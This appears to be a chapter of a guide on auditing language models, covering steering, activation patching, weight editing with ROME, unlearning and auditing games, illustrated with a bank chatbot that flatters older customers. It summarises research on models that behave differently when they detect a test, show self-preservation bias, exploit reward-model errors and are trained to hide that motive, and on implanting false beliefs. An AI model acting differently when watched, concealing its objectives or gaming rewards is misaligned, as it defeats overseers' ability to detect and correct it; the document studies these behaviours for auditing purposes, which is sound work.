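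The most important use for audits is making a model that recognises a test behave as it would in real use. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but nobody could check whether the steered model matched the one customers use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda (2025) built a case where they could check. They trained an open model with 49 billion parameters on documents saying that it adds type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during tests but not in real use. The documents also said that a certain cue always means a test. Further training reinforced the habit, and the model came to write type hints more often when it seemed to be under test.

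The researchers then steered the trained model with a direction taken from the original model, before any of this training. They derived the direction from 16 pairs of real-user and test prompts, which Heidari and colleagues later reused in their study of unstated awareness. Adding it made the model write code as it did in real use, even when the cue was present. An auditor could therefore use the method without knowing how the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. However, the evidence comes from one model with a harmless habit, learned partly from written descriptions. A habit that developed in some other way might be harder to suppress.

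*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this approach to a measure of how strongly models favour their own survival. Suppressing test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left its self-preservation rate almost unchanged. Steering towards awareness lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while the rate of words suggesting awareness rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. Greater test awareness can therefore reduce the model's self-preservation rate, but there was no sign that test awareness had distorted the results without steering.

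Plain instructions sometimes work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker in its output when it judges that a prompt is a test. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that this was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every dataset, and no steering direction reduced it as much. An auditor should try such a sentence first, though it might fail with a model that has learned to distrust these assurances. Steering does not depend on the model believing them.

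Models can be trained to detect steering, however. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a direction to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of directions for concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms. Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it, and on one set of factual questions they were easier to steer than before the fine-tuning. Still, a model that noticed the steering would have another clue that it was being tested.

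### When other components compensate

Removing a component can have little effect even if the component matters. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time from Chinchilla, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Other attention layers then contributed more, and later MLPs that normally counteract such contributions did so less. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of what was lost. If the same happened in the bank's chatbot, a component that added 4 to the gap between "excellent" and "risky" would seem to add only 1.2.

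*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same pattern for single attention heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. Even some heads in the last layer seemed to be repaired, although no later layer exists to compensate for them. This is partly because the rescaling step before the output divides the residual stream by its overall size, so removing something from the stream makes everything that remains count for more. The repair was incomplete, and removing a head still had a small, noticeable effect.

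"Repair" may be the wrong word for some of this. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that, on the task with Mary and John, some heads already push against the heads that supply the name while the model is running normally. Removing the name-supplying heads also weakens this opposition, which looks like repair. Whether or not it is repair, a small effect from removing a component is poor evidence that the component is unimportant. The auditor can first remove the component thought to matter most, then retest the others to see whether any matter more than before.

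Removal can also push activations outside their normal range. If a component's output is usually far from zero, later layers may respond to zeros in ways that reveal nothing about normal behaviour. Adding random noise to the input, another way to make the altered run, can cause the same problem. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of altering the input lead to different conclusions about which components matter, and recommend swapping in another ordinary word. Steering has a similar limit. At some layers and strengths, Heidari and colleagues' interventions made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. If an auditor's intervention had done this to the bank's chatbot, the compliments would have disappeared only because the whole answer had.

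### Dormant pathways

A patch can also produce exactly the expected behaviour by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The problem arises when researchers copy only one direction v, of length 1, from run A into run B:

patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v

where a and b are the component's activations in the two runs. Suppose these have only two entries. The first differs between customers of 71 and 34, but no later layer reads it. The second could switch on the praise, but it is zero for both customers. Let a = (1, 0) for the customer of 71 and b = (−1, 0) for the customer of 34. Copying the whole activation changes only the first entry and has no effect on the answer.

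If the patch instead uses the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, then v·a − v·b = √2, and the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second entry has gone from 0 to 1, and the chatbot praises the plan. The patch has turned a difference that doesn't affect the answer into activity on a pathway that neither customer activates. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the customer's age normally affects the praise through this component.

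Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which learns the direction whose patch best produces the desired answer, and found an effective direction in an MLP that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing to the task. They consider patches to the residual stream less vulnerable, and found a direction there that passed further checks. They showed that copying a single direction is roughly equivalent to a small permanent change to the weights, so a successful edit can also work through a dormant pathway.

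In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions, so the proposed test would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way the directions were trained and evaluated. The dispute is over how often the example describes real models and whether a component with two opposing effects that normally cancel out should be called dormant, not over the example's mathematics.

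*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives auditors a practical check, which compares the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If patching the whole activation changes the gap by 5 and patching one direction changes it by 15, the rest of the activation must change it by about −10.

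They found such excesses almost everywhere. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, changing a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation rather than to maximize its own effect. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the concept. The bank's auditor should report the effects of changing the direction and of replacing the whole activation, and be suspicious if only the first has an effect.

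### Controls

Adding almost any large vector to a model's activations changes its answers, so the auditor needs to know what an unrelated vector would do. The usual control is random vectors of the same length, but Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) point out in *SteerCheck* that vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. They adjusted the strength of the vectors until they all changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral text by the same amount, then compared their effects on sycophancy in Qwen3-14B.

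The direction meant to reduce sycophancy changed the score by 4.23 on average. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect, and 95% of them stayed below 2.35. But random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the original, so they are a weak comparison. For a stricter one, the researchers rebuilt the direction 320 times from the same pairs of examples, randomly swapping which example in each pair counted as sycophantic. Four of the rebuilt directions had a larger effect than the original, so it failed the strict test the researchers had set in advance. This failure is hard to interpret because all four pointed much the same way as the original.

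Directions for other named concepts are also a useful control. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that features related to sycophancy increased evaluation awareness in GPT-OSS-20b about as much as features related to scheming. A researcher who tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming was responsible. For the bank, testing directions for gender or income would show whether the praise depends on age in particular or shifts with any change in the customer's description.

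The auditor should also test the direction on inputs that weren't used to find it. Even on the original data, an average can hide failures. In Luo and colleagues' main test, at least seven of 128 questions moved clearly the wrong way. On separate data, the shift in scores carried over only in Qwen, and the accuracy gain carried over in none of the cases they selected.

Intervening on activations can change behaviours other than the one targeted. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models and scored their answers on 67 behaviours. Each direction changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. Some effects were asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering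 towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angles between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, so an auditor has to measure side effects rather than infer them from the angles.

The most informative side effects to measure are those closest to the behaviour under test. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) examined a standard sycophancy direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had passed a test measuring only whether the model agreed less with users. When researchers also presented true statements, the model agreed less with those too. The bank's auditor should include some excellent savings plans in the test. If the steered chatbot criticises those as well, the direction controls praise in general, not only flattery.

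Finally, to support the claim that age causes the flattery, an auditor needs evidence that the age direction is both sufficient and necessary. Adding the direction for a customer of 34 should produce the compliments, and removing it for a customer of 71 should stop them. If adding it works but removing it changes nothing, another component may be compensating, or the chatbot may not normally use that direction. Removing the suspected backup components at the same time can help distinguish these explanations. Even if both tests succeed, the result applies only to the kinds of messages the auditor tried. The reviewer checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore includes repeating some of the patches and varying the prompts, the measure and the way of altering the input.

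## Editing weights and checking the result

To permanently stop the chatbot from flattering older customers, the bank has to edit the chatbot's weights. The edit can both fix the behavior and test the auditor's explanation, but these two uses have different standards.

The edit is a good repair if it ends the flattery without breaking anything else, and the bank need not care much why it works. A good repair may still provide almost no evidence about where the flattery came from, and the edit has to provide that evidence too if it is used as a test.

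### How ROME changes a fact

Most research on model editing concerns facts, and the best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where a language model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, they used causal tracing, a form of patching that hides the subject's name with noise and then restores activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

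An MLP has two weight matrices, and ROME treats the second, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that enters W when the model reads "Space Needle". The value Wk is the list that comes out, and it adds what the model recalls about the Space Needle to the residual stream. To move the tower to Paris, ROME replaces W with W + Δ so that the same key produces a new value v:

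(W + Δ)k = v

Many different changes Δ would do this. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the values of the other keys in the store. If those keys are k₁, k₂ and so on, it minimises

‖Δk₁‖² + ‖Δk₂‖² + …

This is a least-squares problem with one constraint. Let C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …, where ᵀ turns a column into a row. This matrix, the key covariance, records which directions are common among the keys. Minimising under the constraint gives ΔC = ukᵀ for some list u, so Δ = u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The constraint then determines u, and the result is

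Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every column of Δ is a multiple of v − Wk, the difference between the new value and the old one, which is why the edit is called rank-one. It also means that the value of any other key k′ can move only in that same direction. It moves by v − Wk multiplied by

s = (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose the lists have only two entries, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so multiplying a list by either leaves it unchanged. The edit should map k = (1, 0) to v = (0, 1). The difference v − Wk is (−1, 1), and W + Δ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). An unrelated key, (0, 1), has s = 0, so it still produces (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly resembles k, has s = 0.6, so its value moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). If that key stood for another landmark in Seattle, the edit might have moved its value towards Paris too.

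C is meant to limit this kind of damage, but it protects common keys better than rare ones. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) occurs nine times in the sample used to compute C, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur once each. The formula then gives s = 0.09 for the common key, so its value hardly changes. But (0, 1), whose value the first edit didn't change, now has s = −0.64, and its value moves to (0.64, 0.36). Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. If the bank did the same, C would protect least the things its customers write that seldom appear in Wikipedia.

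ROME also has to find k and v. For k, it puts about 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and averages the resulting keys. For v, it searches for a list of numbers that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. ROME then makes the edit in one calculation.

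ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model edited to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" may still output "the Space Needle" when prompted for Seattle's famous landmark. A later method, MEMIT, makes many edits at once, spread over several layers. AlphaEdit adds a constraint meant to protect unrelated knowledge.

Flattery is harder to edit this way because it has no subject and no single right answer. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) used editing to test whether an expert's way of evaluating things is localised enough to put into a model. Often it was not, or only partly, and edits worked least well when the expert's behaviour was far from the model's own. But the work on deference described earlier reduced deference by zeroing very few weights, so some behaviours can be edited. If the bank can't find such weights, it will have to fine-tune the chatbot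 on better examples. The result needs the same checks whether the bank edits the weights directly or fine-tunes.

### What to check after an edit

An edited model may give the intended answer to one question only because it now gives that answer to every question. To detect this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with related test questions. They use it to check whether the model now prefers the new answer, whether it still does when the question is reworded, and whether it keeps its old answers about similar subjects.

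Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact shows why all three are needed. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it succeeded on 100% of the edited statements and 97% of the rewordings, but the model then answered only 10% of the questions about similar subjects correctly. With ROME, it answered 79% of them correctly, close to the unedited model's 83%. When GPT-2 XL was edited to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, two other editing methods also changed the model's answer about the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, to medicine, while ROME left that answer unchanged.

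Later work added more checks. The table applies the main ones to a repair of the bank's chatbot. The names of these checks vary. *SCAN* (2026), for example, calls the first three reliability, generality and locality.

| Check | What it asks | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Does the edited case now come out right? | A weak plan from a customer of 71 gets the criticism it deserves. |
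| Paraphrase | Does the change survive different wording? | The same happens when the customer mentions grandchildren and a pension instead of an age. |
| Specificity | Do similar cases that were right stay the same? | An excellent plan from a customer of 71 still gets praise. |
| Implied facts | Do the consequences follow? | Asked to rank two equally weak plans, the chatbot doesn't favour the older customer's. |
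| General ability | Can the model still do everything else? | It still calculates compound interest correctly. |
| Many edits | Does the change survive later edits, and does the model? | The repair still works after the bank has made 200 other corrections. |

Specificity is the easiest of these to misjudge, because the auditor has to guess where an edit might have caused damage. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) tested whether editing methods preserved a much wider range of knowledge than the usual benchmarks cover. Methods that had done well on those benchmarks scored below 90 out of 100 on the wider test, and in some cases below 60.

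### Does a successful edit confirm the explanation?

Meng and colleagues used ROME to test their own account of where facts are stored. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject's name. Causal tracing had identified the same location, which they took as confirmation of their account.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, looked at individual facts instead of averages. They used causal tracing to measure how strongly each layer's MLPs carried each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then edited the facts at different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best where the traced effect is strongest.

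Tracing results barely helped predict how well ROME worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). One reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

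Hase and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. A fact may be stored at layer 16, and an edit at layer 6 may still change it. Causal tracing could therefore still be right about where a model carries a fact. Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing address different questions, so a successful edit may add nothing to the evidence from tracing.

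The problem extends beyond facts. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) starts from earlier work that found the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, where a probe could best tell true answers from false ones. Steering those heads made the model more truthful, while steering 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect. An auditor would probably have accepted this as good evidence that the 16 heads control truthfulness.

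But the steering directions came from the same activations as the probes, and this favoured the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, but editing random heads often worked just as well. They then edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these were each enough on their own, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. If several unrelated places can each control a behaviour, controlling it from one of them is poor evidence that the behaviour normally comes from there.

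Other researchers have defended localisation by judging edits on more than whether the answer changes. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. They think such methods mostly find the components that turn a recalled fact into an answer, because those affect the output most directly. Earlier MLPs retrieve stored information about the subject and add the fact itself to the residual stream. If an edit changes only the later components, a different kind of question may still elicit the old fact.

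To test this, the researchers used 1,567 athletes and the sports they play. They identified the lookup layers as those where a probe's accuracy at predicting the athlete's sport rose sharply. They then fine-tuned three models to give some athletes the wrong sport, changing only the lookup layers, only the components found by other methods, or the whole model. All the edits used the same sentence format. When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over to a meaningful extent. Models with those edits gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in the other ways.

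Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the edited prompt gave the new answer, while Guo and colleagues measured whether the edit carried over to questions it had not been fitted to. The two results are compatible. Edits in many parts of a model can change its answer to one prompt, but knowing the mechanism may help to choose an edit that also works on other questions. So far the evidence for this comes from simple facts and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and finding the lookup layers took manual analysis.

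An edit can therefore support an explanation, but only if the auditor also tests the alternatives. If the bank's auditor thinks that a certain MLP causes the flattery, they should fit equally strong edits to other MLPs and compare the results. Suppose all the edits stop the compliments, but only the edit to the suspected MLP still works with new wording and leaves deserved praise alone. That is some evidence for the explanation. If all the edits do equally well, the comparison gives the bank several possible repairs but no new evidence about the cause.

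### Editing under realistic conditions

For a repair, whether the edit works in use matters more than the cause. Early papers measured success in unrealistic ways and reported rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers, then asked the same questions again under normal conditions. The edited models were right 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier work. ROME reached 58.5%, while GRACE, a newer method that stores edits in an added module, reached 1.2%.

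Two features of the older tests explain most of the gap. One is teacher forcing, in which the test feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts each next token. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets the first token wrong, the test supplies the right one and the model continues from there, whereas in real use it would continue from its own mistake.

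The other is that the tests cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues found that edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going. One kept repeating Röntgen's name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly began with "April 1st" but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". With ROME on Llama-3-8B, a language model used as a judge accepted 95.4% of answers when they were cut to the right length, and 47.8% when the edited model stopped by itself. The bank could make the same mistake if it checked only the first sentence of each reply, because a repaired chatbot might begin by criticizing the plan and still end by calling it excellent.

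Even a correct full answer may come from a crude association. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, is English. The edited models also tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods tested failed on such negated sentences. The models did the same when the edit itself used the negated sentence, so the words between the name and the answer seem to have mattered very little. All the methods also did much worse when the model had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false.

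Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found a similar shortcut in MEMIT. After editing one fact about a subject, they asked about a different fact about the same subject. The edited models still favoured the new answer in 70 to 75% of cases, as if they had learned to give it whenever the subject came up. When the question was the same but the subject was different, the models favoured the new answer in only 18 to 21% of cases.

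They also explain that this is hard to avoid because the edit only specifies what the model should do with one sentence. Countless versions of the model would satisfy it while behaving differently on other inputs. The editing method and details such as when the optimisation stops determine which version results. A perfect score on the edited sentence therefore doesn't, by itself, show how the model behaves elsewhere.

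However, Ye and colleagues are more optimistic. Most tests of implied facts ask the model to complete a long sentence, such as one about the position held by somebody's father. Ye and colleagues instead applied the same older editing methods to recent chat models and asked complex questions in ordinary conversation. The models often recalled the edited fact and reasoned from it correctly, and this worked better in stronger models. Some of the poor results above may therefore be due as much to older models and unnatural tests as to the edits.

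This helps anyone adding a fact, but it could make removing one harder, because a model that reasons well might work out the old answer from related knowledge that the edit left in place. Auditors should test the repaired model as customers will use it, with reasoning switched on if they will have it on.

### Many edits in sequence

A bank that repairs its chatbot once will probably do so again. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections one after another and tested the models at the end. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT, which had worked reasonably well for single edits, were right less than 1% of the time. Simple fine-tuning of one layer did best, at 40.5%. The models had also lost most of their unrelated knowledge. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 edits, the first batch of edits worked well initially but less well after each new batch.

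These failures are easy to detect with the right tests, but many evaluations don't include them. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested five combinations of model and editing method, with 1,000 edits each. In three of them, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to the level of guessing. Yet the edits counted as 100% successful, and the usual specificity check looked normal.

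More worryingly, editing can damage a model without changing its benchmark score. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with a gentle form of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and the model's MMLU score stayed at 62.75%. Anand then tested the model on facts that nobody had edited, giving it documents that agreed or disagreed with its memory. The edited model was much worse at choosing which documents to rely on. Among the quarter of decisions it was most confident about, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Its accuracy on questions answered from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents fell from 59.2% to 47.1%.

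Random weight changes of about the same size had almost no effect, so the edits themselves seem to be responsible. The model had also become considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. An auditor who measured this would have known that something was wrong, but not what. Similarly, when researchers edited out deference to users, the models also became less responsive to reliable corrections. Both side effects concern how a model weighs evidence, which tests of individual facts don't measure. A savings chatbot that looks up interest rates could easily have this problem.

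### How deeply does an edit hold?

An edited model can repeat an implanted fact without treating it like the other facts it has learned. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. It tests whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it as true in its activations.

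The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model used this fact, they asked it for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. They also challenged the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and by having another model argue against the fact for four turns.

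AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest, leaving no coherent belief that could withstand challenge. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because AlphaEdit accepts only single statements and the researchers had to split the detailed stories they wanted to implant. Telling the model the false fact in its instructions worked well in related tasks but failed under challenge. Training on thousands of generated documents that treat the fact as true worked best. The resulting beliefs usually survived the debate, and giving another model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference.

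Even this method had trouble with absurd claims. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An auditor who tried only one of these tasks would have wrongly predicted the model's behaviour on the other.

Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probes classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, both after document training and when the false claim was only in the model's instructions. Yet the instructed model stopped asserting the claim under pressure. A truth probe uses only the model's activations, and passing one is not enough to show that a belief will last.

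In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and searched for any direction that separated false statements from true ones. After training the model on generated documents, they could identify most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. They caution that a detectable difference doesn't prove the model disbelieves the falsehoods. For instance, the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected that.

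An easier way to challenge an edit is to express doubt about the new answer. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses prompts that reject the new answer and ask the model to think again, and stronger ones that restate the old fact and pretend the model has already apologised. The bank's auditor could test the repair the same way by having a 71-year-old customer reply that a friend's adviser called the plan brilliant. If the chatbot immediately agrees, the repair has changed little beyond its first answer.

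### Removal and suppression

A repair that survives these challenges may still have only suppressed the old behaviour, meaning that the model keeps the knowledge or trait but something stops it from showing. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to block unwanted knowledge during training meant to delete it. In the model's outputs, this can look exactly like removal until something disables the block.

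Unlearning is the removal of knowledge from a trained model. Researchers consider it successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026). The bank would compare its edited chatbot with one trained on the same transcripts minus the undeserved compliments. Retraining a large model from scratch usually costs too much, but the bank only fine-tuned an open model, so it could repeat just the fine-tuning and get a good comparison.

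An auditor can also look for the old knowledge directly. Guo and colleagues trained probes on athletes whose sport had not been edited, then applied them to athletes whose sport had. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes still detected the original sport almost every time in the early layers, even though the model now gave the new answer. They detected it least often after edits to the lookup layers. So edits to the lookup layers had changed more of the model's stored knowledge, while those guided by causal tracing had mostly changed its output.

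A probe would be less helpful to the bank. The chatbot must represent a customer's age for legitimate purposes, such as applying pension rules, so a probe should still detect age after a perfect repair. To find out whether age still leads to praise, the auditor should repeat the patching and steering tests on the edited model. If steering slightly harder towards "over 64" brings the compliments back, the connection is probably still there.

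The most direct test is relearning. Using a method from Deeb and Roger, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited model on the original answers for half of the changed facts and tested it on the other half. The retraining data doesn't include the answers to the second half, so if the model recovers them, it must still have had them. After edits guided by causal tracing, up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a variant with retraining text that covers the same topic but leaves out the answers.

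The test works only if the two halves are independent. Guo and colleagues could not use it after changing every basketball player's sport, because a model that relearned half of them could guess the rest. Similarly, if the bank retrained its chatbot to flatter 50 older customers, even a model that had never learned to flatter might start flattering others. The auditor should retrain both the repaired chatbot and a model that never learned the habit, in the same way. If the repaired one learns to flatter much faster, the repair probably suppressed the habit rather than removed it.

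Further training on harmless or even unrelated data also sometimes restores removed knowledge unintentionally, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* and *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) both found.

Suppression may be good enough if the bank keeps the weights private and never trains the chatbot again. If it updates the chatbot every month or releases the weights, it needs better evidence of removal.

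### Why an edited model needs a new audit

Passing a check is evidence about the kind of input tested. Suppose the auditor runs 300 new pairs of conversations on the repaired chatbot and finds no flattery. If flattery still occurred in 1% of such pairs, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for conversations like these. The calculation doesn't cover long conversations in which the customer argues back, unless some of the 300 were of that kind. It is also valid only if the bank didn't use the same conversations to develop the repair.

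The results of the original audit also don't carry over automatically, because that audit examined a model with different weights. It may have found that the chatbot handled documents well and had no other serious flaws, but Anand's experiment shows that edits can damage an ability nobody meant to change while general test scores stay the same. The auditor also has to recheck any probe or activation oracle fitted to the old model, especially for the layers after the edit.

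Both versions are available, and the bank knows exactly which weights it changed. For a rank-one edit, the auditor can therefore run thousands of real conversations through the original model, compute the share s for each key, and read the new chatbot's answers where s is furthest from zero, because the edit changed those inputs' values most at that layer. Small changes can still grow in later layers, so the auditor should also compare the two versions on a random sample of conversations and repeat any test whose failure would be serious. For the bank, that would include testing whether the chatbot still warns customers of every age about a plan that could lose them their savings.

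## Measuring whether auditors find planted behaviours

An audit that finds no flaws in the bank's chatbot, original or repaired, is reassuring only if it would probably have found a flaw had there been one. Nobody can calculate that probability from real models, because nobody has a complete list of their flaws. Researchers therefore plant flaws in models and count how many the auditors find.

In an auditing game, one team trains a behaviour into a model, then trains the model not to reveal it. A second team investigates the model without knowing what the first did, using a fixed set of tools and working to a time limit. A judge then compares the second team's conclusions with what the first team did. The share of planted behaviours that auditors find is an estimate of the audit's detection rate. Including models with nothing wrong also gives an estimate of the false-alarm rate, which is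 the share of those models that auditors flag.

### Anthropic's 2025 game

The best-known auditing game is the March 2025 audit of the model that put chocolate in sushi. During training, a chatbot often gets its scores from a reward model, a second AI system trained to imitate human judgements. Anthropic invented 52 reward-model errors, then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents, such as blog posts and academic papers, that described these errors as real. This taught the model about the errors but did not make it exploit them. A second stage of training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

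The researchers held back the other five as a test, and the model exploited those too. The only thing connecting the 52 behaviours is the belief that reward models rate them highly, so a model that adopts ones it never practised presumably does so to score well. This gave auditors a clear right answer to find. At first the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores, which would have made the audit easy, so the researchers trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

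Four teams then investigated the model, three of which could also search a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to identify its cause and everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the full list of behaviours.

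The teams catalogued odd answers and asked the model to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the opening of its answer as if it were making private notes about what not to mention, and it sometimes continued by mentioning reward models. The team without access to the training data failed. The other three succeeded by finding the small part of the data that described the errors, after which they could read the list of errors there or ask the model for it.

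With only one such team, nobody can tell how much of its failure came from its access and how much from its skill. One reader of Anthropic's announcement doubted that this team was as good as professional jailbreakers.

The fastest team used one researcher and took 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features became active, and found one that responded to training documents about reward model errors. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence located the documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents discuss AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so finding the documents did not require access to the model's activations.

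The SAE did better when the search started from a symptom. A search for text similar to an omelette recipe containing chocolate returned other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward model errors. An SAE can therefore connect a strange answer to a cause that a text search would miss. However, this SAE had an advantage because its training data included the invented documents.

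Three successes in four attempts is also weak evidence about detection rates. Even if the teams had been interchangeable, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%. The invented documents probably also made the model easier to audit than one whose flaw developed gradually through reinforcement learning, with no documents explaining it. When researchers gave the audited model an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs revealed information about the errors, which they describe as a side effect of their training method.

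Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B that was harder to trick into revealing the errors. The original model revealed them in 11.4% of samples when asked to continue a third-person description of "the assistant", and in 1.2% when made to write the user's messages. Both rates were close to zero for the copy after concealment training.

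They also tried a ready-made SAE that had never seen the invented documents. One of its 20 most active features responded both to the documents and at the points where the model exploited an error, for example by adding pointless decimal places or recommending a film. But in the unmodified Llama, this feature mostly responds to text about chemistry and technology, so its usual description would hardly have alerted an auditor. The researchers did not run a game with this model, and they say they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped anyone win.

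### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can restart an AI agent from the same point as often as they like, with a different set of tools each time. A tool's uplift is the change it makes to the same agent's success rate.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigator agent that played Anthropic's auditing game with chat, data search and interpretability tools. Single runs succeeded 13% of the time. The agent tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

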